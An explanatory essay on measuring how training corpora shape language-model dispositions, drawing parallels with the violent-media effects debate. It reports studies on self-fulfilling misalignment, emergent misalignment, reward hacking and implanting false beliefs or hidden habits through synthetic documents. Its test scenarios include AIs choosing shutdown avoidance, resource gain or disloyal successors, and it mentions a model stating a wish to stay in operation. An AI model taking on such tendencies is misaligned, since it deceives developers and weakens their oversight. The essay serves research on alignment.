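# Measuring how training data shapes model dispositions, with lessons from the media effects controversy

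## What media research and model training have in common

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of text, called its corpus. Researchers have begun to alter the corpus on purpose, for example by adding posts from toxic forums or removing stories about evil machines. They train a model on the altered corpus, observe how it behaves, and draw conclusions about its lasting tendencies. Psychologists and communication researchers similarly spent decades studying whether violent films, television and games make audiences more aggressive, and they still disagree.

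Both lines of work ask the same thing. Had the exposure (the text a model trained on, or the media a person consumed) been different, and everything else the same, how would behaviour differ? As a formula:

Effect = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]

The outcome Y is a score for the behaviour of interest, such as the share of a model's answers that a grader marks as harmful, or the number of times a child hits a doll. x₁ is the exposure under study and x₀ is the alternative. Y(x₁) is the score a given model or person would get after x₁, and Y(x₀) is the score the same model or person would get after x₀. E is the expected value, the average over whatever varies by chance or between individuals. For people, this is mostly individual differences, and for models it is the random choices in a training run, which are fixed by a number called the seed.

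The formula compares outcomes under two different exposures, not behaviour before and after one exposure. In their review *Human Aggression*, Anderson and Bushman (2002) wrote that long-term consumers of violent media can become more aggressive than they were earlier, or than they "would have become without such exposure". Only the second comparison describes an effect, because children change a great deal as they grow up, whatever they watch, and a model's behaviour shifts throughout training, whatever is in the corpus. Nobody can observe both Y(x₁) and Y(x₀) for the same child, so researchers use other children to estimate the missing outcome, and much of the argument is about how comparable those children are.

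In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) define the causal effect of a property of the training data as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to that property. A property can meet this definition even if the behaviour has other causes and persists without it. Media researchers had already applied similar reasoning. In *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues (2003) held that violent media are neither a necessary nor a sufficient cause of aggression, and compared a boy who plays violent games and has never killed anyone to a heavy smoker who does not have lung cancer. Neither case shows that the exposure left the risk unchanged. Similarly, one polite answer from a model trained on a lot of toxic text does not show that the text had no effect.

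### How developers train a language model

Training starts from a network whose parameters, its adjustable numbers, are random. In pretraining, the model receives general text in small units called tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −ln p, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The training program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. It repeats this with each new batch of text, and each repetition is called a step.

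According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), developers often train models on trillions of tokens, and recent production systems use hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter, although roughly 20 would make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. This training produces a base model, which continues any document it is given in the same style, whether that is a legal brief or a hostile forum thread.

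Next comes midtraining, a shorter run on selected text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term had no standard definition. It defines midtraining as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the first and more than the second, usually a mixture of general text and specialised material such as code and mathematics. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the purpose of midtraining as strengthening particular skills, such as reasoning and handling long documents, without losing general ones. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly.

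Each training stage starts from the parameters the previous stage produced. A forum post in the pretraining corpus can therefore affect the finished assistant only if its effect on the parameters survives midtraining and post-training. An experimenter can measure Y after any stage but has no reason to expect the same result each time.

### What it means to credit a model with a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. An untouched glass is fragile because it would break if it fell. A single rude answer from a model is only an output, and an accurate explanation of how blackmail works shows only knowledge. A model has a disposition to blackmail if it resorts to blackmail in many situations where that would serve its goal. Training on new text nearly always changes what a model knows, so an experimenter who wants to report a changed disposition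 has to show that the model also behaves differently across many situations.

Some philosophers hold that having beliefs and desires is just having the right dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to language agents, programs that combine a language model with memory and planning. On this view, such an agent has beliefs and desires if its dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) is sceptical that language models have character, meaning a stable and integrated set of emotional dispositions. It argues that character requires a body to regulate, continuity through time and an integrated self-model, and that the internal representations of emotion that researchers have found in language models do not supply these.

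Experiments on training data need only the thin sense of disposition, in which behaviour is regular enough across prompts that a difference between two models shows up again on new prompts. They do not have to settle that dispute. Psychologists of aggression use a similar standard. Anderson and Bushman count a person's features as stable if they stay consistent over time, across situations, or both. Consistency over time is hard to apply to a model, whose parameters ordinarily stay fixed between conversations. The nearest equivalent is probably whether a tendency persists after further training.

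Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code might begin to give cruel advice about marriage. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts a case only if both the prompt and the bad content fall outside the subject of the narrow training, so insecure code written in response to an unrelated prompt does not qualify. The model's behaviour must also have really changed, since a model that has only become less capable may give bad answers by accident. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as uneven across test questions, and two models with the same overall rate may misbehave in entirely different ways.

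### The dispute over violent media

Alarm about entertainment is much older than research on it. Critics in the nineteenth century blamed cheap crime novels for juvenile delinquency, and later critics moved on to films, radio dramas and comic books, as the United States Supreme Court recounted in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The first attempt to gather evidence was the Payne Fund studies, a series of questionnaire studies of cinema from around 1930, according to a history by the public broadcaster WGBH. The question became urgent with television, which reached 94% of American homes in the 1960s. Violent crime doubled that decade, and in 1968 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on the causes of violence.

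The best-known experiment, from the start of that decade, is Bandura, Ross and Ross's (1961) *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*. They worked with 72 children at Stanford University's nursery school. They first rated the children's aggressiveness, put children with similar ratings in groups of three, and randomly assigned the members of each group to watch an aggressive adult, a calm adult or no adult. The aggressive adult spent most of a ten-minute session attacking an inflated "Bobo" doll in odd and recognisable ways, such as sitting on it, punching its nose, hitting it with a mallet and shouting "Sock him in the nose". An experimenter then frustrated each child by offering attractive toys and taking them away, and led the child to a different room without the adult. Observers there scored twenty minutes of play in five-second intervals.

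The children who had watched the aggressive adult copied the attacks and the phrases, which the other children hardly ever produced. This is strong evidence of imitation, because the acts were so unusual and the children were randomly assigned to see them. It is much weaker evidence of a general disposition to aggression. The groups did not differ in ordinary punching of the doll or in play with toy guns. Children who had seen the aggressive adult used the mallet on other objects more than children who had seen no adult, but the difference was not statistically significant. They clearly did so more than children who had seen the calm adult, who also scored below those who had seen no adult. On this measure, then, the calm adult may have lowered aggression more than the aggressive adult raised it, and the estimated effect of the aggressive adult depends on which group is used as the baseline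 x₀.

Anderson and Bushman's general aggression model, which they assembled from five older theories, offers one explanation of how brief exposures could add up to a lasting change. In any single encounter, features of the person (traits, attitudes) and of the situation (a provocation, a weapon in view, hot weather) affect thoughts, feelings and bodily arousal. These shape a quick judgement of what is going on, sometimes a slower second judgement, and then an action. Each encounter also serves as practice. According to the model, repeated exposure to violent media rehearses aggressive scripts (learned patterns for how an encounter goes), builds up hostile expectations and dulls the emotional response to violence, which in time changes the person's personality.

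By 2003 Anderson and colleagues considered the scientific debate "essentially over". Their case rested on agreement between methods. Randomised experiments can establish cause and effect, but for ethical reasons they can only study mild and short-lived aggression. Surveys can cover serious violence but provide little evidence about what caused it. Studies that follow children for years fall somewhere in between. If all of them agree, the strengths of each method should make up for the weaknesses of the others. This argument is reasonable as long as the methods are not all biased in the same direction.

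Critics thought the studies agreed much less than that. Jonathan Freedman, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, had reviewed every study published in English. In *Review of Violence's Impact Isn't a Rehash* (2000), an article for the Los Angeles Times, he called much of the research excellent but said that far fewer than half of the studies gave any support to the idea that violent media do harm. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, criticized the methods as well as the results. In *New Evidence Suggests Media Violence Effects May Be Minimal*, an article for Psychiatric Times, he argued that viewers pick media to suit their moods and goals, that journals prefer to publish positive findings, and that researchers had no standard way to score outcomes, so they could choose, perhaps without noticing, the scores that fitted their hypothesis. A preference for positive findings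 could bias the results of every method in the same direction.

Defenders of a media violence effect replied in *Twenty-Five Years of Research on Violence in Digital Games and Aggression Revisited* that experimental and long-term data contradict the critics, and that surveys show a vast majority of researchers agree with the defenders. Ferguson cites surveys for the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is partly about wording. Ferguson notes that scholars agree more readily that media violence affects "aggression" than that it contributes to assaults, particularly when the survey leaves "aggression" undefined.

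The dispute spread beyond psychologists because politicians wanted to act on the answer, and they needed a short version. In 1972 a scientific committee reported to the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health officer. As WGBH summarises its report, the committee had found preliminary signs of a causal relation, which held only for some children, already predisposed to aggression, and only in some contexts. The Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, left out the word "preliminary" when he told Congress that year of an "overwhelming consensus" that televised violence has an adverse effect on certain members of society. Medical and psychological associations later issued their own statements, and in 2013 a group of 238 scholars asked one of them, the American Psychological Association, to retire its policy statements on media violence.

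Courts became involved because some proposed remedies restricted speech. In 2005 California passed a law against selling or renting violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. Games count as protected speech, so the state had to show that the law was necessary to deal with an actual problem. In *Brown*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that California had conceded it could not show a direct causal link and that nearly all the research was correlational. He added that Anderson had testified to the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, which the state had not restricted. The state bore the burden of proof, so ambiguous evidence counted against it. A psychologist could therefore think the effect quite likely and still agree that California should lose. The majority expressly allowed that violent games might "present a problem".

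### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

*Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) used model training to study media audiences. The experiment started with BERT, an early language model trained only on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and trained it further on the output of different groups of news outlets. It then compared the adapted models' word predictions, such as whether "major" or "minor" was more likely in a sentence about a threat, with opinion polls. The models could predict what audiences said. But because the audiences had chosen their outlets, a match shows that the text carries information about their opinions but not whether the text produced those opinions.

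The problem that people choose their own media runs through the whole media literature, and it is worse if the general aggression model is right. In Anderson and Bushman's account, what people have learned affects which situations they seek out and avoid, and an aggressive child loses calm companions and gains aggressive ones. Exposure and behaviour then reinforce each other for years, and a survey measures them partway through. A model under training has no influence over its data. The developer fixes the corpus, can randomly assign different versions of it to copies of the model, and can record every token in order. Ethics is also much less of an obstacle. An experimenter can train a model on extremely vile text and then test it, in a closed environment, for conduct that no psychologist would try to provoke in a child.

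Researchers can even train identical copies of a model and change only one piece of the data. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small models, eight seeds under each of four conditions. Models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical for the first 199 steps. At step 200 of 9,536, Speck and Shepard replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch for three of the four models with each seed. The new row carried a short passage about a real person, a passage about an invented one, or random characters. The fourth model kept its original row. Fifty steps later, in all eight seeds, the models that had received one of the two prose passages predicted it better than the models that had received the other, by about 0.04 nats (the unit of the −ln p penalty). At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference.

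For the invented person, that is good evidence of forgetting, because the final test could detect a difference of 0.025 nats. For the real person, the evidence is weaker, because the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, 0.079 nats, was larger than the original effect. One passage in 2.5 billion tokens is also a tiny exposure compared with a whole forum. Even with a perfect comparison, Speck and Shepard still had to decide what to measure and when. The same swap moved the parameters 44% as far as a change of seed would, but it had only 3% of the seed effect on a test of whether two models can be blended without losing accuracy.

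Running such pairs from scratch is far too expensive for large models. As a cheaper alternative, Nadkarni and colleagues propose returning to a copy saved partway through training, editing the relevant documents in the next stretch of text, retraining on that stretch alone and comparing the result with the original.

Models depend on their training corpus far more than human audiences depend on any one film, which limits the comparison between them. A film adds two hours to a life that already contains parents, school, friends and many other films, so a child who never sees it can still talk and still knows what a punch is. Nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from its corpus. Removing all the text of one kind may also remove vocabulary, whole topics, and even the information that a certain behaviour exists. The model may then score well on a test of that behaviour because it lacks the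 knowledge needed to interpret the questions. Keeping everything else the same is therefore much harder when removing text from a corpus than when removing a film from a child's life.

Imitation also means something different in the two fields. Bandura and his coauthors had to run an experiment to show that children copy what they see, whereas a base model copies because pretraining rewards nothing else. Continuing a toxic thread with more toxicity therefore shows only that the model learned the text. Psychologists count an act as aggression only if the person means to cause harm and believes the target wants to avoid it. Counting a model's hostile replies cannot establish whether anything in the model deserves to be called intent.

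The text that most changes people's attitudes may not be the text that most changes models. Research on human readers has found that absorption in a concrete story changes attitudes more than direct argument does. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports something close to the reverse for models trained on sets of 100 passages about animal welfare, where openly evaluative and moralising language shifted the models more than concrete, sensory description of the same scenes. Those were brief additional training runs, and pretraining on trillions of tokens may work differently. But anyone who argues that a novel must be harmful in a training corpus because it strongly affects its readers needs separate evidence about models.

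## Removing or adding text and retraining the model

The most direct way to get such evidence is a data ablation, which compares a model trained on an altered corpus with one trained on the original.

Interest in using this method to study dispositions grew out of a worry about the text on AI in language models' training data. The web contains decades of stories about murderous computers and, more recently, many predictions that advanced AI will deceive its makers. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict such text becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. This hypothesis is now known as self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with what a model's developers want.

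Some readers objected that a clever model would work out that deception is possible, so hiding the text would achieve little. TurnTrout replied that training on text in which AI deceives might strengthen a model's tendency to deceive, whatever the model knows. Another reader, Bronson Schoen, raised a harder problem. An earlier analysis had estimated which training texts contributed most to a model's statement that it would prefer to stay in operation. The top result was a script about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the next was a story about a man dying of thirst who meets a snake. A model can evidently learn about self-preservation from stories about people, so a corpus without any robots might produce much the same statement.

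A third reader suggested further training a small existing model on gloomy documents about AI. TurnTrout thought similar evidence already existed, and wanted the documents mixed at random into the pretraining data instead. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*.

### Finding the text, changing it and refilling the gap

A pretraining corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents, so a program has to find the target documents. The simplest program is a blocklist, which flags any document containing certain words. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, is better at judging what a document is about but takes more compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined the two to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous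 biology, then flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of the corpus was not flagged and needed no further review, so the classifier only had to review the rest. The whole process used less than 1% of the compute used for training.

Their numbers also give an idea of how often a blocklist is wrong. In the midtraining data, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents. When the classifier reviewed the flagged documents, the filter removed 4.96%, so the classifier labeled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless.

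False alarms are a bigger problem the rarer the target is. Suppose a fraction π of all documents really belong to the target, and the filter catches a fraction r of these while flagging a fraction f of the whole corpus. Then

Share of removed documents that belong to the target = πr / f

If 2% of a corpus were about AI (a made-up figure) and a filter flagged 9.3% of the corpus, including all the AI documents, only 22% of the removed documents would be about AI. The experiment would mostly test the effect of removing other text. When a filter misses AI documents, they stay in the "filtered" corpus, which usually makes the measured effect too small. An experimenter can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, and both O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

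If filtering shortens a corpus by 9%, the model also gets 9% less training. The experimenter therefore needs to refill the corpus to its original length, and the replacement text becomes part of the treatment. Drawing again from the remaining documents is easy, but the model then trains on some of them twice, and the mix of subjects shifts away from those the filter removed. For part of their data, O'Brien and colleagues instead used documents that the blocklist had flagged but that had passed the classifier. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same, so that they would not remove biology in general along with the dangerous part.

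Adding text avoids the need for a filter, but the web rarely contains enough of the right material, so experimenters have language models write it. Machine-written documents have a recognisable style and are repetitive. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained models on documents that encourage compassion for animals, and they report that the choice of language model used to write the documents substantially changed the results.

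Every model should be trained the same way except for the text. This is difficult because adding or deleting documents usually reshuffles everything else. Speck and Shepard could swap a single row of text and leave the rest of training unchanged, but nobody can do that with a tenth of the corpus. The final test can also be flawed, most obviously if its questions resemble the added documents so closely that a model can do well by recalling them.

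### Four models trained on different text about AI

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Every model had pretraining on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtraining on another 50 billion tokens, which included multiple-choice questions to familiarize it with the test format. One model trained on the unfiltered corpus, and its pretraining was an earlier run by O'Brien and colleagues. A second trained on a corpus with most of the text about AI removed. The other two trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

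The blocklist for the filtered model was written by hand. Some terms were enough on their own to remove a document, including the names of fictional machines such as Skynet, companies such as OpenAI, AI safety organisations, and technical vocabulary such as "LLM" and "transformer". A document was also removed if it contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word from one of several lists of negative terms. Those lists included "kills" and "evil", but also "goals", so the rule would presumably remove a report on a robot football match.

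Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents to tune the list. They aimed to catch all 230 that showed intelligent non-humans in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the corpus. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Catching all 230 would be reassuring but not conclusive, because even in a random sample that had not been used for tuning, that result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.3% (the m for which (1 − m)²³⁰ = 0.05). These documents were not a random sample, and they were used for tuning. Tice and colleagues replaced the removed text by drawing at random from the remaining documents, so the filtered pretraining corpus had 453.5 billion unique tokens and 46.5 billion repeated ones.

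The test has 4,174 questions, all written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Each describes a situation and offers an AI two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned action usually brings some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. Claude based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

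Language models wrote the synthetic documents around the article questions, not the textbook questions. For each article question, they produced about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the misaligned action and about 2,800 in which it chose the aligned one, with its reasons. The documents totaled nearly 15 million, or about 11 billion tokens, and included news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries.

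This table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training:

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

Each row is a single trained model. Each score is an average over eight versions of the prompt. Half of the versions reverse the order of the two options, so a model that guessed or always picked the first option would score 50%.

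Filtering lowered misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. This supports Tice and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary web discussion of AI makes models less aligned, but it doesn't show that negative portrayals are responsible, because the filter also removed neutral news about AI companies, technical writing on machine learning, and any favourable articles that used the same vocabulary. One deleted document reported on a public meeting about military ethics, and another was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking. To isolate the effect of negative portrayals, an experimenter would have to delete only those.

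The filtered model might also just know less, and Tice and colleagues think it is probably ignorant of many of the considerations the questions raise. But ignorance alone should push its score towards 50%, and the score moved further away. Perhaps a model that has read very little about AI defaults to answering as a decent person would. The same model's answers did move towards chance on a personality questionnaire, where it scored higher than the unfiltered model on unpleasant traits such as narcissism. So whether filtering appears to help depends partly on the test.

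Adding the misalignment documents had much less effect than one might expect from the hypothesis. Misaligned choices rose by 6 points on the article questions, which the documents had covered, and not at all on the textbook questions. Similarly, children in Bandura's experiment copied the particular attacks they had seen but did not punch the doll more in ordinary ways. The rise on the article questions took misaligned choices from slightly below 50% to almost exactly 50%, so the model had no real preference for the misaligned action.

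The alignment documents had a very large effect. The drop from 45% to 9% on the article questions could come from training on thousands of documents about each situation. The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is more important because it could not come from this, at least not so directly. But a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both concern the standard worries of AI safety, such as deception and the pursuit of power. The result therefore shows only that the effect extends to new questions on familiar themes. The evidence for broader effects is mixed. On the personality questionnaire, the alignment model scored lower than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the models barely differed on the five broad traits that psychologists use most, such as extraversion and agreeableness.

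The cleanest comparison in the table is probably between the two models trained with added documents, which differ by 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions. Both were trained on the same amount of machine-written text about AI, in the same formats and about the same situations, and the main difference was what the AI did. That is good evidence that a model can learn a pattern of choices from descriptions of how AI systems behave. The comparison can't show how much of the drop from 45% to 9% came from the AI's good behaviour and how much came from training on a lot of extra text about AI in high-stakes situations. Measuring that would require another model trained on neutral documents of the same kind.

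Tice and colleagues also added the alignment documents to the filtered corpus. The resulting model chose the misaligned action about 4% of the time on both question sets. With the documents but no filter, the rates were 9% on the article questions and 6% on the textbook questions. Filtering lowered the rates by far fewer percentage points when the documents were included, but the rates were already low and had little room to fall. On the article questions, filtering removed a larger proportion of the misaligned choices with the documents (54%) than without them (31%). On the textbook questions, it removed a smaller proportion with the documents than without them. A developer deciding whether to filter could fairly conclude that it adds little once the documents are included, but that conclusion doesn't help much in judging whether the two changes work by the same mechanism.

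The content of the added text mattered a great deal. In midtraining, Tice and colleagues tried two collections of stories with admirable AI characters. One collection rewrote classic fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. Both did much worse than the documents written around the test questions. One possible explanation is that stories are mostly plot and scenery, so they contain fewer descriptions of AI behaviour per token. Another is that the stories took place in situations quite unlike the test. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to the test may be the main reason the other documents worked better. Stories about the same dilemmas as the test would help to separate the two explanations.

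### Early, late or throughout

The same study varied when the models saw the synthetic documents. The models in the first table saw them throughout pretraining and midtraining. Other models started from the unfiltered one and saw them only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end. The percentages are again misaligned choices, on article and then textbook questions:

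| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Share of text at that time | Misalignment documents | Alignment documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | about 1% | 50.8%, 40.1% | 9.2%, 5.9% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | about 1% | 67.2%, 59.8% | 6.0%, 4.3% |
| Last billion tokens | 500 million | 50% | 73.5%, 67.9% | 0.9%, 0.6% |

Documents added late in training had larger effects on the base models, even though there were far fewer of them. In particular, misalignment documents added at the end of training produced a model that clearly preferred the misaligned action, including on the textbook questions.

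The models in the first two rows trained on the same mix of synthetic documents in midtraining, and the only planned difference is that one had already trained on 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining. With misalignment documents, the extra training seems to have lowered misaligned choices by 16 points on the article questions and 20 on the textbook questions. More of the same text couldn't do that if exposures simply added up and then faded. Tice and colleagues tracked the model with the extra training during midtraining and found that its misalignment dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps, although the share of misalignment documents hadn't changed. They have no explanation, and with one model per condition, the result could be partly chance.

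The results for late documents are useful to a developer who wants to instil a tendency with little training, but they are a poor guide to the effect of ordinary web text. In the run that added synthetic documents at the end of training, they filled half of about 240 training steps. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, had just gone back up to three quarters of its pretraining peak. The test came before training on other text could undo the change. Natural discussion of AI is spread thinly over hundreds of billions of tokens, and most of it comes long before the end of training. It is also full of disagreement, jokes and product reviews, while every synthetic document in a set makes the same point. The late run shows that text of this kind can shift a model, but I would not treat the size of that shift as an estimate of how much web text has already shifted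 models.

Timing is difficult to study on its own, because changing when an intervention starts usually changes its dose too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their intervention was harmful web text rewritten with warnings and context, and examples of refusing harmful requests. Some models received it from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining before receiving it, and a last group trained only on safe text throughout.

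With ordinary text generation, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and those trained only on safe text were the least safe. The researchers had inserted tags into harmful text, and the ranking changed when they used a generation method that discards any continuation the model predicts a tag will follow. This method worked best when the tags were present from the start of training. The best starting time therefore depended on the generation method, even for the same models.

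A model that starts at 60% also gets only about 40% of the full dose. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must also matter because safety did not rise steadily with the amount of intervention text. Their result rules out that more is always better, but a medium dose could still be best regardless of when it comes. A better test would give every model the same number of intervention tokens at the same density and vary only the block's position.

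### Training an existing model on new documents

In the study by Tice and colleagues, one complete training run, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000, and the resulting model was still far behind commercial ones. Most researchers who want to test an idea about training data instead use synthetic document finetuning. They take an existing model and train it further on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text.

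Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe how to add text that teaches a model a false claim, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F. They write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then lists types of document that would exist in that world, and drafts and revises documents of each type. The researchers train a model that is already a finished assistant on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document starts with a tag that the model doesn't learn to produce. Without the web pages and the tag, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. The researchers train only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, which takes less compute than training the whole model.

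The method worked well for claims that weren't absurd. Models used these claims in tasks that involved them only indirectly, such as programming an oven, and usually held on to them when another model argued the opposite. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as the error when asked to criticise a text.

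Changing what a model believes does not necessarily change its dispositions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learned to reward hack also became more misaligned on other tests. Instructions during training that presented the hacking as acceptable largely prevented this. Training on synthetic documents taught a model the same idea, that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned, and the model expressed it even under hostile questioning and in debate. But the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. An experimenter who had checked only the model's beliefs would have expected the documents to work.

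Effects from small amounts of added training can also disappear quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 documents, and it scored 77% on their test of compassion for animals. A model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The first model learned from about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the second from about 0.2 million, so this isn't a fair comparison of formats. The first model's advantage was gone after 5,000 examples of unrelated assistant training.

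Training a finished assistant on documents may also damage it in ways that researchers could mistake for a finding. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, gave models hidden habits, such as promoting themselves, by training them on documents that described those habits. Afterwards, one model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, although the documents had nothing to do with him. Its preferences also became less consistent. Its consistency score, the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of items, where P is the probability that the model prefers one item to the other, fell from 65% to 33%. A score of zero would mean that the model chose at random every time. If a model like this starts lying about unrelated subjects, the lies could be an effect of what the documents said or a side effect of the damage.

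Nutter and colleagues propose a cheaper approximation to midtraining, which they call grafting. They train the adapter on the base model, and then add the resulting change in parameters to the finished assistant:

Grafted model = finished assistant + (base model after documents − base model)

Grafting left the assistant much less confused about what is real and kept its preferences more consistent. It was at least as effective as direct training at making the assistant believe in the companies and people invented in the documents. But on the larger of the two main models, the effect on behaviour again did not match the effect on belief. Grafting averaged 43 out of 100 for the intended behaviour, compared with 75 for direct training and 27 for the untouched model.

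Grafting also reuses the post-training of a model that never saw the documents. It assumes that post-training would have changed the altered base model in the same way, so testing whether the documents change how a model responds to post-training requires running post-training again.

Neither grafting nor document finetuning can test the effect of removing text. A finished model has already been trained on every story about HAL 9000 in its corpus, and training it further on kinder documents only shows the effect of adding them. TurnTrout's question was about text that is already on the web. To answer it, experimenters have to remove that text before training, and if it is spread throughout the corpus, they have to repeat pretraining.

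## Choosing the comparison text

The measured effect of a data ablation includes the effects of every difference between the two corpora, intended or not. Media researchers had this problem in their video game experiments, because the violent and non-violent games differed in much more than violence.

### Violence, frustration and competition

*Competence-Impeding Electronic Games and Players' Aggressive Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors* (Przybylski, Deci and colleagues, 2014) repeated a widely cited comparison of two games. The violent game, Marathon 2, is a shooter that players control with a mouse and 20 keys. In the non-violent game, Glider Pro 4, they steer a paper aeroplane with two keys. A beginner at Marathon 2 may spend much of a 20-minute session struggling with the controls, so any hostility afterwards could come from the shooting or from that struggle.

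Among the 99 students who took part, Marathon 2 players found the controls harder, and players who struggled with the controls of either game reported a larger rise in hostile feelings. But overall, hostility did not differ between players of the two games. Irritable people may rate controls more harshly, so the ratings alone can't show that awkward controls make people hostile.

Better evidence comes from Tetris, a puzzle game with no violence. Przybylski and colleagues randomly gave 141 students simple or awkward controls, and the awkward controls raised hostile feelings. In another experiment, 47 students held a hand in painfully cold water for 25 seconds, then played either ordinary Tetris or a version that supplied the least useful piece in 75% of rounds. When asked how long the next participant should hold a hand in the water, the ordinary group answered 22 seconds on average and the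 frustrated group 30. Frustration alone can evidently produce the kind of result that other researchers had attributed to violence, although recommending a longer time is not quite the same as wanting to hurt someone.

To isolate the effect of violence, the team edited a single game, Half-Life 2. In one version, players shot their opponents, who bled and died. In the other, they made opponents float up and vanish, while the landscape and rules stayed the same. All 101 students practised first and found the controls equally easy in both versions. The estimated effect of violence on hostile feelings was slightly negative, although the margin of error allows an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation. A later experiment used the same two versions and also varied practice. Ten minutes of practice lowered hostility, and the violence again made no detectable difference.

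Violent games also tend to be more competitive. In *The Effect of Video Game Competition and Violence on Aggressive Behavior*, Adachi and Willoughby (2011) had students rate games on violence, competitiveness, difficulty and pace to find a pair that differed only in violence. They chose Conan, a game of sword fights, and Fuel, a racing game. Another 42 students each played one of the two for 12 minutes, then prepared a cup of hot sauce for a stranger they were told disliked spicy food. The aggression score combined the amount of sauce with its hotness.

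The scores for the two games were almost the same. Adachi and Willoughby concluded that violence alone is not enough to raise aggression, and added that a larger sample would not have changed the result because the estimated effect was zero. The second inference is mistaken because, with 21 people per game, the margin of error is about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction, so a real effect of moderate size could easily have gone unnoticed.

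Their other experiment used four games that players rated similarly for difficulty and pace, with 15 students per game:

| Game | Violence (1–7) | Competitiveness (1–7) | Hot sauce score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortal Kombat vs. DC Universe (fighting) | 5.2 | 6.1 | 0.90 |
| Fuel (racing) | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.79 |
| Left 4 Dead 2 (shooting zombies) | 5.9 | 3.1 | −0.78 |
| Marble Blast Ultra (rolling a marble through a maze) | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.91 |

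The scores vary with competitiveness, not violence. The gap between the competitive games and the others is about a standard deviation, which is surprisingly large for a few minutes of play. Small experiments that find a significant effect often overestimate its size. The experiment also used only one game of each kind, so some other difference between the games could be responsible.

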